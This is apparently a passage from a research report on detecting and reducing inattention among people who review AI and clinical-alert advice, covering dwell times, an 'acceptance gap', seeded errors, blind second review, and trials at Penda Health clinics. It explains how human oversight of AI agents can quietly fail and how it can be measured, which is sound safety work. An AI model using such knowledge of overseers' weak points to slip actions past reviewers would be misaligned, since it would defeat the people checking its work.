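If the gap is zero, the auditor can check whether the alerts contained too little information by giving them to a rested colleague with plenty of time. If the colleague achieves a wide gap, the alerts contained enough information. A wide gap suggests that the reviewer is making good decisions, but it doesn't prove that the reviewer used the advice, since someone who judged every case independently could also achieve one.

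### Signs of inattention in ordinary records

Checking validity takes expert time, so organisations may look for signs of disengagement that are easier to check in the records they already keep. Each sign has at least one innocent explanation.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People open the advice less often | The title contains all they need, or a colleague has dealt with it | Measured at work |
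| Very short dwell times | The alert is brief or familiar | Measured at work, but not tested against known errors |
| Review time does not rise with complexity | Long items can be routine | Proposed for AI agents |
| Responses drift over a shift | Different cases arrive later in the day | Supported by an experiment with planted errors |
| Fewer requests for evidence | The reviewer already knows the case | Proposed for AI agents, with a similar behaviour measured among doctors |
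| Fewer comments | The advice has improved, or nobody answered earlier comments | Not tested as a measure of attention |
| Final decisions never move from first ones | The first decisions were already right | Used in laboratory experiments |

Advice that nobody opened cannot have influenced the decision, so uptake records can reveal disengagement. They are much weaker evidence that people used the advice they did open. The breast radiologists who looked at the AI's results and usually dismissed them would have had 100% uptake.

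Comments are harder to interpret. Irritable comments helped one hospital group find broken alerts, so a drop in comments may mean that faults are going unreported, but it may also mean that they have been fixed. An analyst could check the comments on an alert known to be broken, where a lack of complaints would be more worrying.

### How long people look

Researchers have collected a great deal of data on dwell time. *Alert dwell time* (McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues, 2015) showed that old log files can be enough to calculate it. The median was 8 seconds for 25,965 drug interaction alerts over three years. The ten most frequent alerts had a shorter median than alerts that appeared only once. Prescribers may have stopped reading the common ones, or they may simply have recognised them. The longest dwell time was 82 minutes, and the prescriber was presumably doing something else for most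 of it.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019) timed 1.2 million alerts at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. Clinicians closed 67% of inpatient alerts in under 3 seconds and 26% in under 2 seconds. The researchers think many of the fastest responses were habitual, with little conscious thought. Clinicians took a median of 2.2 seconds to accept an inpatient alert and 2.5 seconds to cancel one, so they were no more likely to have read an accepted alert carefully than a cancelled one.

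Some of these alerts were short enough to read in that time. At four words a second, a fairly typical reading speed, Duke's seven-word notice about a missing follow-up provider takes less than 2 seconds to read, while a 26-word warning about a patient with both a blood thinner and an epidural takes 6.5 seconds. A 3-second cut-off would wrongly flag people who read the notice and miss people who skipped most of the warning. It would be better to set the cut-off by the length of each alert, though someone who has seen a warning fifty times can recognise it without rereading it.

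During the study, Duke also introduced an alert that asked doctors to explain how they would respond to a patient's uncontrolled blood pressure. The median dwell time was 10 seconds in the first two months, fell to 6 seconds in the third and stayed there. Doctors may have learned where to find the right option or settled into choosing the same option every time.

Patient-safety alerts stayed open for a median of 5.2 seconds, compared with 2.6 for the others, which suggests that doctors paid some attention to content. But safety alerts were also rarer, and closing them was more likely to require a typed reply or a changed order, which takes time whether or not the doctor thinks about the alert. Elias and colleagues could not tell whether longer dwell times were associated with better decisions.

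Comparing the same reviewer's times on different items avoids some of these problems. Mitchell and colleagues propose watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays constant, or that fail to rise as an AI agent's work becomes more complex. If a programmer spends 6 seconds each on a 10-word command and an 80-word one, she can't have read all of the longer command, which would take about 20 seconds. But length is only a rough guide to complexity. A 300-line change that renames a variable needs less thought than a one-line change to the rule for issuing refunds.

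### Changes in how people respond

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether people disagree with an AI agent less over time, which could mean that they are giving in rather than that the agent is improving. Timing can help separate these explanations. Because a tired reviewer recovers overnight while an agent's improvement lasts, rejections that fall every afternoon and rise again every morning suggest fatigue, unless the afternoon's cases are easier. Putting cases in random order would rule that out, but hospitals and other services with urgent work can't always do so.

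This signal has better support than most of the others because Anthropic's testers refused fewer planted dangerous commands late in a session. Tracking each tester through a whole session would show whether they had tired or whether careless testers had got through more requests.

Requests for evidence are a more direct sign that someone is examining the advice. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether overseers ask for more information when the stakes rise. Hospital software can already measure something similar. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* tracked what primary care clinicians did immediately after opening 616 alerts that did not interrupt their work.

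| Type of alert | Followed at once by viewing the patient's record |
|---|---|
| Recommended a medicine | 55% |
| Recommended a test | 47% |
| Gave information only | 28% |
| *All tracked alerts* | 34% |

The clinicians' behaviour varied with the type of alert, as expected if they were reading at least part of each one. When they did not open the patient's record, they left the alert on screen for a median of 15 seconds, long enough to read a short message. Some probably didn't need the record, since a doctor who has just seen the patient may already know what it contains. A fall in how often clinicians open the record for one type of alert would be more informative than a low overall rate, which also depends on how many alerts are purely informational.

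To find out whether advice still changes decisions, an organisation has to record what people would have decided without it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this "pre-commitment" partly because it leaves an audit trail. Suppose a reviewer's first decision differs from the AI's in 30 cases, and the AI is right in 20 of them. If the reviewer keeps the first decision in all 30 cases, the advice has changed none of them, including the 20 it would have corrected.

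| Reviewer | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs the advice | 16 of 20 | 1 of 10 | 70 points |
| Never switches | 0 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 0 points |
| Always switches | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 0 points |

This is the acceptance gap applied to disagreements. It detects both reflexive dismissal and reflexive approval from the same data, which few other signals do. But it requires enough disagreements, and a reviewer whose first decisions are nearly always right will have few chances to switch to good advice. People may also enter a careless first answer because they know they can change it later. They would then seem to rely heavily on the AI when they had only postponed their thinking.

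Mitchell and colleagues mention that another AI agent could watch for signs of declining oversight and alert or assist the user. Such a monitor would have the same weaknesses as the signals it used. If it treated every fast approval as careless, it would send more false alarms to people who already get too many.

### Planting errors to see who catches them

The best-known seeded errors are the fictional threats that software projects into airport X-ray images. According to *Covert Testing*, an archived page by the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), any carry-on bag a screener checks could show a projected bomb or bomb part. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, described three ways the TSA measured screeners' performance in 2016: these projected images, annual proficiency reviews, and covert tests in which people try to carry prohibited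 items through a checkpoint.

An organisation that planted errors in AI output to test its staff would need to stop any missed error from causing harm. This is fairly simple for invoices or code, because software can remove the error before anyone pays the bill or releases the program. A planted sepsis alert on a working ward is harder to make safe, because a conscientious doctor might respond by leaving a patient who needs her. Hospitals could use simulated patient records instead, but doctors would then know they were being tested.

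A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every seeded error without paying attention, so the organisation also needs to know how often the reviewer rejects sound items. The acceptance gap for approvals is the difference between the rejection rates for seeded errors and sound items.

The number of seeds determines how precise the result is. If a reviewer's true catch rate is d and the organisation plants n errors, the measured rate will usually fall within this distance of the true one:

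margin = 1.96 × √(d(1 − d) / n)

"Usually" here means about 95% of the time. The table gives the margin when the true catch rate is 50%. It also estimates the number of real errors from the catch rate, assuming that reviewers caught half of the seeds and found 30 real errors.

| Seeded errors | Margin | Estimated real errors | Range allowing for the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±22 points | 60 | 42 to 107 |
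| 100 | ±10 points | 60 | 50 to 75 |
| 400 | ±5 points | 60 | 55 to 67 |

An auditor can correct inattentive reviewers' misleading error counts by using the share of seeded (deliberately planted) errors they catch. This catch rate reflects both what share of items the reviewers examine and how likely they are to spot an error in the items they examine. If the seeds are easier to spot than real errors, the estimate of the total number of errors will be too low.

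In a small programme, chance variation can easily look like a change in attention. Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 items a month and the organisation adds 20 seeds. If the reviewer catches 70% one month and 50% the next, the 20-point fall is well within the margin of error of about 30 points for comparing two such months. Collecting 100 seeds would take five months, and the reviewer's attention could change in the meantime.

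Combining the results of ten reviewers would provide 200 seeded errors a month and a margin of error of about 7 points for the team. This is a good way to test whether the process works, but a poor way to tell whether each reviewer is paying attention. A team average of 50% could mean that all ten catch half of the errors, or that five catch them all and five catch none.

### Asking another person to decide blind

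In a blind second review, another qualified person judges a random sample of the same cases without seeing the first person's decision. Ideally, the second reviewer doesn't see the AI's recommendation either, because two people who copy the same AI will agree. The pharmacists who reviewed overridden interaction alerts were not blind, since they knew a prescriber had already decided to go ahead. Some may have hesitated to contradict a doctor, which would make the overrides look better than they were.

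Simple agreement rates are misleading when almost every case has the same answer. Suppose one reviewer rejects 30 of an AI agent's 1,000 actions, and a careful second reviewer also rejects 30. Even if the two lists have no actions in common, the reviewers agree on 940 of the 1,000 actions, or 94%.

| First reviewer | Rejections in common with the second reviewer | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|
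| Careful | 20 | 98% |
| Rejects 3% at random | About 1 | About 94% |

The first reviewer's decisions were unrelated to the actions, but a manager who saw 94% agreement might still be pleased. The manager would learn more by checking how many of the second reviewer's 30 rejections the first reviewer had also made.

Unlike seeding, blind review tests people on the errors the AI really makes, but it needs many more cases. If 3% of actions deserve rejection, 500 second reviews will produce about 15 informative cases, fewer than 20 seeded errors would provide. The second reviewer can also be wrong or tired. When two reviewers disagree, a third person may need to decide who was right before anyone concludes that the first was careless.

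An organisation can learn more by using both methods and comparing the results. If reviewers catch 80% of seeded errors but only 40% of the real errors that second reviewers find, the seeds are probably too easy or too recognisable.

### Objections to monitoring the overseers

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring attention, sometimes second by second, is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to evaluate staff. Junior doctors who click through useless alerts might then face criticism for a problem the hospital created. An organisation could reduce this risk by reporting results only for teams, deleting individual timings quickly and agreeing with staff on how it will use the results. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed seed could lead to a break, a change of task or retraining, none of which punishes the worker.

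Team averages can hide reviewers who have stopped checking the AI's work. This may be acceptable for invoices, where an occasional missed error does little harm. It is harder to accept when a reviewer is the only person checking what an AI agent does to a company's live database. In that case, there is a reasonable argument for testing individuals, provided they know about the tests and have enough time to do the job well.

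People may also change their behaviour to satisfy the measure. Mitchell and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. Reviewers can easily fake some of the passive signals by waiting ten seconds before clicking, opening a patient's record without reading it or typing a meaningless comment. Targets for override rates can do more damage, as with the hotline workers who accepted scores they doubted because managers were counting their disagreements.

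The acceptance gap is harder to manipulate than the override rate. If managers tell reviewer B to accept more alerts, and he starts accepting half of them at random, his override rate falls from 90% to 50% but his gap remains zero. To widen the gap, he has to accept a larger share of valid alerts than of invalid ones, which is what the organisation wants. He could still cheat if he learned which cases the auditors would check, so they should choose those cases after he has made his decisions.

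Seeding has a more serious problem when reviewers can recognise the tests. The TSA wrote that its officers learned to spot covert testing methods, and that testers then had to start again with tests that were harder to detect. Suppose reviewers of AI output recognise 30% of seeds as tests and catch all of those, but catch 40% of the others. Their measured catch rate would be 58%, although they would catch only 40% of real errors.

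The tests also need checking. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* summarised the GAO's view that the TSA's covert test results were of questionable value. According to HSToday, the TSA hired a contractor to run independent validation tests, but it did not require airport staff to implement the resulting national recommendations or track whether they did. In 2019, GAO's *Aviation Security* concluded that the tests had improved but that the TSA still needed to base more of them on risk and to address the vulnerabilities they exposed. These criticisms concern covert tests rather than projected images, but an organisation that plants errors in AI output could make the same mistakes.

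Seeding can also give reviewers a false impression of the AI. If an AI makes 10 errors in 1,000 items and the organisation adds 20 faulty items, reviewers see 30 faults in 1,020 items, and the apparent error rate rises from 1% to 2.9%. They may lose trust in good output and reject more of it. Adding only five seeds a month would raise the apparent rate to about 1.5%, but collecting 20 would then take four months. Telling reviewers after each decision whether the fault was planted would help them judge the AI only on its own errors, but it would also teach them what seeds look like.

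Seeding makes errors more common, which may also make people more vigilant. This is welcome but complicates the measurement. If reviewers catch 60% of errors during seeding, their catch rate may have been lower before and may fall again afterwards. An organisation that seeds for one month a year would learn little about the other eleven. Low-level seeding throughout the year would give a more accurate picture of how people normally work.

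### What hospitals monitor after launch

There is some evidence that hospitals seldom monitor clinical AI closely once it is in use, but *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) goes too far in concluding that oversight "vanishes". According to the article, a review of 12 studies found none that reported a formal mechanism for continuing oversight by clinicians after launch, but such mechanisms could exist without being reported. The article also doesn't identify the review, so readers cannot check how it chose the studies or what it counted as a formal mechanism.

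Studies often leave out this kind of information. *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a review of how clinical staff take part in developing and testing AI, found that reporting was inconsistent and often selective. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* describes an apparent exception, the multi-site RAPIDx AI trial, which collected feedback from doctors and nurses during deployment and adapted the software to local needs. Such feedback provides some oversight, though not necessarily formal safety oversight.

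Other evidence supports a more modest version of the claim. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) reports a survey in which, in 2022, about a quarter of American hospitals were using AI imaging tools cleared by the Food and Drug Administration, with little comprehensive piloting or monitoring.

Hospitals that monitor their AI may still not learn whether anyone is paying attention to it. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* reviewed 39 sources, two-thirds of which were opinion papers, narrative reviews or simulations. It found only one guideline, which gave limited advice on what to measure. The most often reported measures, such as sensitivity and predictive value, compare the AI's output with patients' actual conditions, so they would not reveal that doctors had stopped reading the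 output.

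## Trials of ways to restore attention

An organisation that finds its reviewers disengaged can send them fewer alerts, coach them, let them adjust the advice, or make them think before they see it. Most trials of these remedies measured how often people followed the advice. That rate can rise without anyone paying more attention. Accepting more alerts at random, for example, raises it but does not widen the acceptance gap.

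### Fewer and ranked alerts

One way to make important alerts stand out is to rank them by severity. Paterno and colleagues compared drug interaction alerts at two hospitals, only one of which did this. According to *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*, clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital with ranking and 34% at the other. The summary doesn't mention whether clinicians could override these alerts. Software that blocks dangerous orders may protect patients well, but it would produce a 100% acceptance rate even if nobody read the alerts, so this result doesn't necessarily show that clinicians were paying attention.

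Hospitals can also remove less important alerts. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes a Baltimore hospital that did so in January 2014, keeping only warnings about severe interactions. The share of drug orders that triggered any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and acceptance of alerts rose from 5.3% to 7.4%.

| Type of alert | Accepted in the five months before | Accepted in the five months after |
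|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 2.1% of 19,217 | 3.9% of 4,461 |
| Duplicate order | 7.7% of 18,544 | 7.7% of 23,290 |
| Allergy | 21.4% of 2,274 | 17.9% of 2,199 |

Acceptance of interaction alerts nearly doubled, but this could have happened without any change in behaviour, as with the pharmacists whose override rate fell after their hospital removed irrelevant alerts. The researchers could not rule this out, because the earlier records did not separate severe alerts from intermediate ones.

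The other alerts provide a better test because the hospital hadn't changed them. If clinicians had been ignoring them because of overload, acceptance should have risen once the load fell, but it stayed the same for duplicate orders and fell slightly for allergies. In Yan's experiment with an AI assistant, people who received 10 requests instead of 18 likewise did not block more of the unrequested actions. Removing useless alerts still saves time, but these results give little reason to expect people to read the remaining ones more carefully. Even after the change, clinicians at the Baltimore hospital dismissed 96% of warnings about severe interactions.

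### Letting people adjust the advice

People who have seen an algorithm make mistakes may accept it more readily if they can correct it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested this in three experiments in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. In the first, 288 people used nine facts about each of 20 school students to forecast each student's percentile rank on a maths test. They knew that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some had to choose between using only the model's forecasts and using only their own. Others could choose the model and still change its forecasts, either by up to 10 percentiles each or by any amount for ten of the students.

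People who could adjust the model's forecasts were considerably more likely to choose the model, and their forecasts were more accurate as a result. In the second experiment, how much they could adjust the forecasts made little difference. The researchers concluded that people wanted some control over the forecast but did not especially want more.

The improvement does not require participants to think harder about the students. Suppose a participant would have forecast 90 and the model forecasts 60. If she can adjust the model's forecast by at most 10 percentiles, the highest she can enter is 70, so her weight on advice is at least (70 − 90) / (60 − 90) = 0.67, however carelessly she makes the adjustment.

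Limiting each adjustment to 10 percentiles is useful when the aim is accurate forecasts from a good model. It works poorly for correcting the model's worst mistakes, because a person who notices that a forecast is 40 percentiles too low can correct only a quarter of the error. Letting people overrule a fixed number of forecasts avoids this problem until they reach that number.

*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) pooled 89 results from 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion. The average effect was 0.23 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person who received an intervention was less averse to the algorithm than 59% of people who didn't. Changes to the setting in which people used the algorithm had a larger effect, of 0.55 standard deviations, or 71% by the same calculation.

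One approach the meta-analysis recommends testing further is to tell people how many others found the algorithm useful. This might persuade someone to try good advice they would otherwise have rejected. But someone who follows an algorithm because it is popular has not examined its advice, and would follow it just as readily if it were wrong. Reducing aversion therefore helps only where people trust the algorithm less than they should.

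### An AI tool that clinicians opened but often ignored

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested its AI tool, AI Consult, in unusual detail. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who can diagnose and prescribe but are not doctors. The tool uses an OpenAI language model to comment on the clinician's notes during a visit.

In the first version of the tool, clinicians had to click a button to get advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months of 2024, helped by training and support from colleagues. Clinicians rated about a third of the responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. Some said they used the tool only for complex cases, so they could miss advice on cases they wrongly thought were simple.

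The advice changed little despite high uptake and praise. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits in which clinicians had asked for the tool's most detailed advice. In 62%, the clinician changed nothing in response. Often nothing needed to change, but in 362 visits the clinician kept a potentially harmful plan despite helpful advice.

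Clinicians acted on 22% of the beneficial advice and 58% of the harmful advice, an acceptance gap of minus 36 points. Inaction may explain part of this gap, which is worse than random clicking would produce. An audit of the most serious cases found that most involved omissions, such as the tool endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the notes. Leaving those notes unchanged could count as following harmful advice, while leaving notes unchanged after good advice would count as ignoring it, so a clinician who never read the advice could appear to prefer harmful advice.

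### Coaching and faster warnings

Penda redesigned the tool to check every visit automatically. The new version shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell that clinicians can ignore, and a red pop-up that they must acknowledge but need not obey. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on its introduction across 39,849 visits in early 2025. Penda gave access to about half of its clinicians, chosen at random. For the rest, the software ran in the background and recorded the warnings it would have shown.

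These hidden warnings make the study much more informative than an ordinary override log because they show how often clinicians resolve a problem without being warned about it. The Virginia sentencing records lacked this comparison. At first, the tool seemed to make little difference, as 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red warning.

Penda then watched clinicians at work and found that the advice often arrived too late to use, so it cut the average delay to under three seconds. It also appointed respected colleagues as coaches, discussed cases in which a warning had helped, and told clinicians how their rate of unresolved warnings compared with their peers'. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

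Independent physicians also rated a sample of the notes without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how much less often clinicians with the tool made errors than those without it.

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction during active support |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% (not significant) | 16% |
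| Treatment | 4% (not significant) | 13% |

Clicking "acknowledge" more quickly could not have reduced errors, so the fall in errors suggests that clinicians were doing more than clearing warnings to improve their scores. Nor could it explain why they began to trigger fewer red warnings. The share of visits whose first check produced a red warning fell from 45% to 35%, with no similar fall in the other group.

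It is less certain that the coaching caused the improvement. Penda made the software faster at about the same time, and clinicians had longer to get used to it. The uncertainty ranges for the two periods overlap for every type of error. The physicians could judge only the clinicians' notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyse it.

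The support also helped some clinicians less than others. By the end, the tenth of clinicians who responded best left almost no red warnings unresolved. Those with the highest rates of unresolved warnings improved less and then slipped back, and Korom and colleagues suspect that they were generally disengaged. A rate near zero isn't necessarily ideal, because clinicians should reject wrong warnings. Ranking staff by unresolved warnings could create the same pressure to agree that the Allegheny County hotline workers described.

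A trial focused on patient outcomes began at Penda's clinics four days after that study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the new version, and added no incentives to use it. Experts judged 92% of 1,000 red warnings mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

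Partial compliance is a modest sign of attention, since a clinician usually has to read advice to follow only part of it. But the experts judged only 28.4% of the clinicians' responses to be justified. Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and treatment plans, although the software let them copy suggestions directly into the record.

Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of other patients. The difference was not statistically significant, and the estimate favoured the tool after adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures but could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

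### Making people think before they see the advice

Cognitive forcing functions are design features that interrupt people who would otherwise accept advice by habit. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists serve a similar purpose. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them with 199 online participants. Participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a photograph of a meal and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

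One design made people answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, then let them change their answer. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button. The researchers compared these designs with ones that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, the three designs reduced the share of people who followed it from 64% to 48%.

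However, overall accuracy hardly changed. The table shows the share of correct ingredients. The middle column is approximate because it is calculated from the other two.

| Design | When the AI was wrong | When the AI was right | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 40% | 42% |
| Immediate suggestion | 8% | 72% | 56% |
| Forced thought | 27% | 67% | 57% |

People who had to think first were 19 points more accurate when the AI was wrong, but apparently about 5 points less accurate when it was right. The gap between how often people accepted good advice and bad advice widened from about 8 points (72 − 64) to 19 (67 − 48), so they were better at telling them apart. But good advice was three times as common as bad, so rejecting more of it cancelled out most of the gain. The 5-point loss was calculated from rounded averages and could be partly due to chance.

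This is why a remedy for following bad advice can worsen the neglect of good advice. If the AI is wrong on a share p of questions and both effects stay the same size, then

change in accuracy = 19p − 5(1 − p) points

Forced thought raises accuracy only if the AI errs on more than about 21% of questions. At an error rate of 5%, it would lower accuracy by almost 4 points. An organisation might still accept that loss if following bad advice does far more harm than rejecting good advice, as when an AI agent proposes to delete a database. Forced thought would make less sense for a sepsis alert that doctors already dismiss too often. Showing advice only on request is particularly risky there, because Penda's clinicians often didn't ask for it.

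*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) says that users often found the most effective forcing designs frustrating or cumbersome. In the 2021 experiment itself, participants rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex. Their average ratings for trust and willingness to use the system were also lower for these designs, but those differences were not statistically significant. The experiment lasted only about 15 minutes. A 30-second wait on each of the hospital detector's 108 alerts would add 54 minutes, and doctors might soon learn to spend the wait doing something else.

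### Breaks, rotation, feedback and grouped approvals

None of these trials tested rest breaks or moving reviewers between tasks, although the fatigue models predict that both could help. An organisation could test breaks by assigning them at random and comparing how often reviewers with and without a break reject seeded errors and sound items. If breaks raised both rejection rates equally, they would have made reviewers stricter but not more attentive.

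Some indirect evidence supports giving people feedback on the errors they missed. Programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed more hidden faults after they saw how their earlier solutions had performed, though practice may also have helped. Penda's clinicians also received feedback, but it covered unresolved warnings rather than confirmed mistakes.

Grouping an AI agent's requests for approval would interrupt programmers less often and might help them see what a series of commands is meant to do. It would also let someone who approves by reflex authorise a whole group of commands with one click. A trial would therefore need to count the dangerous commands people approve, as well as the time they save.
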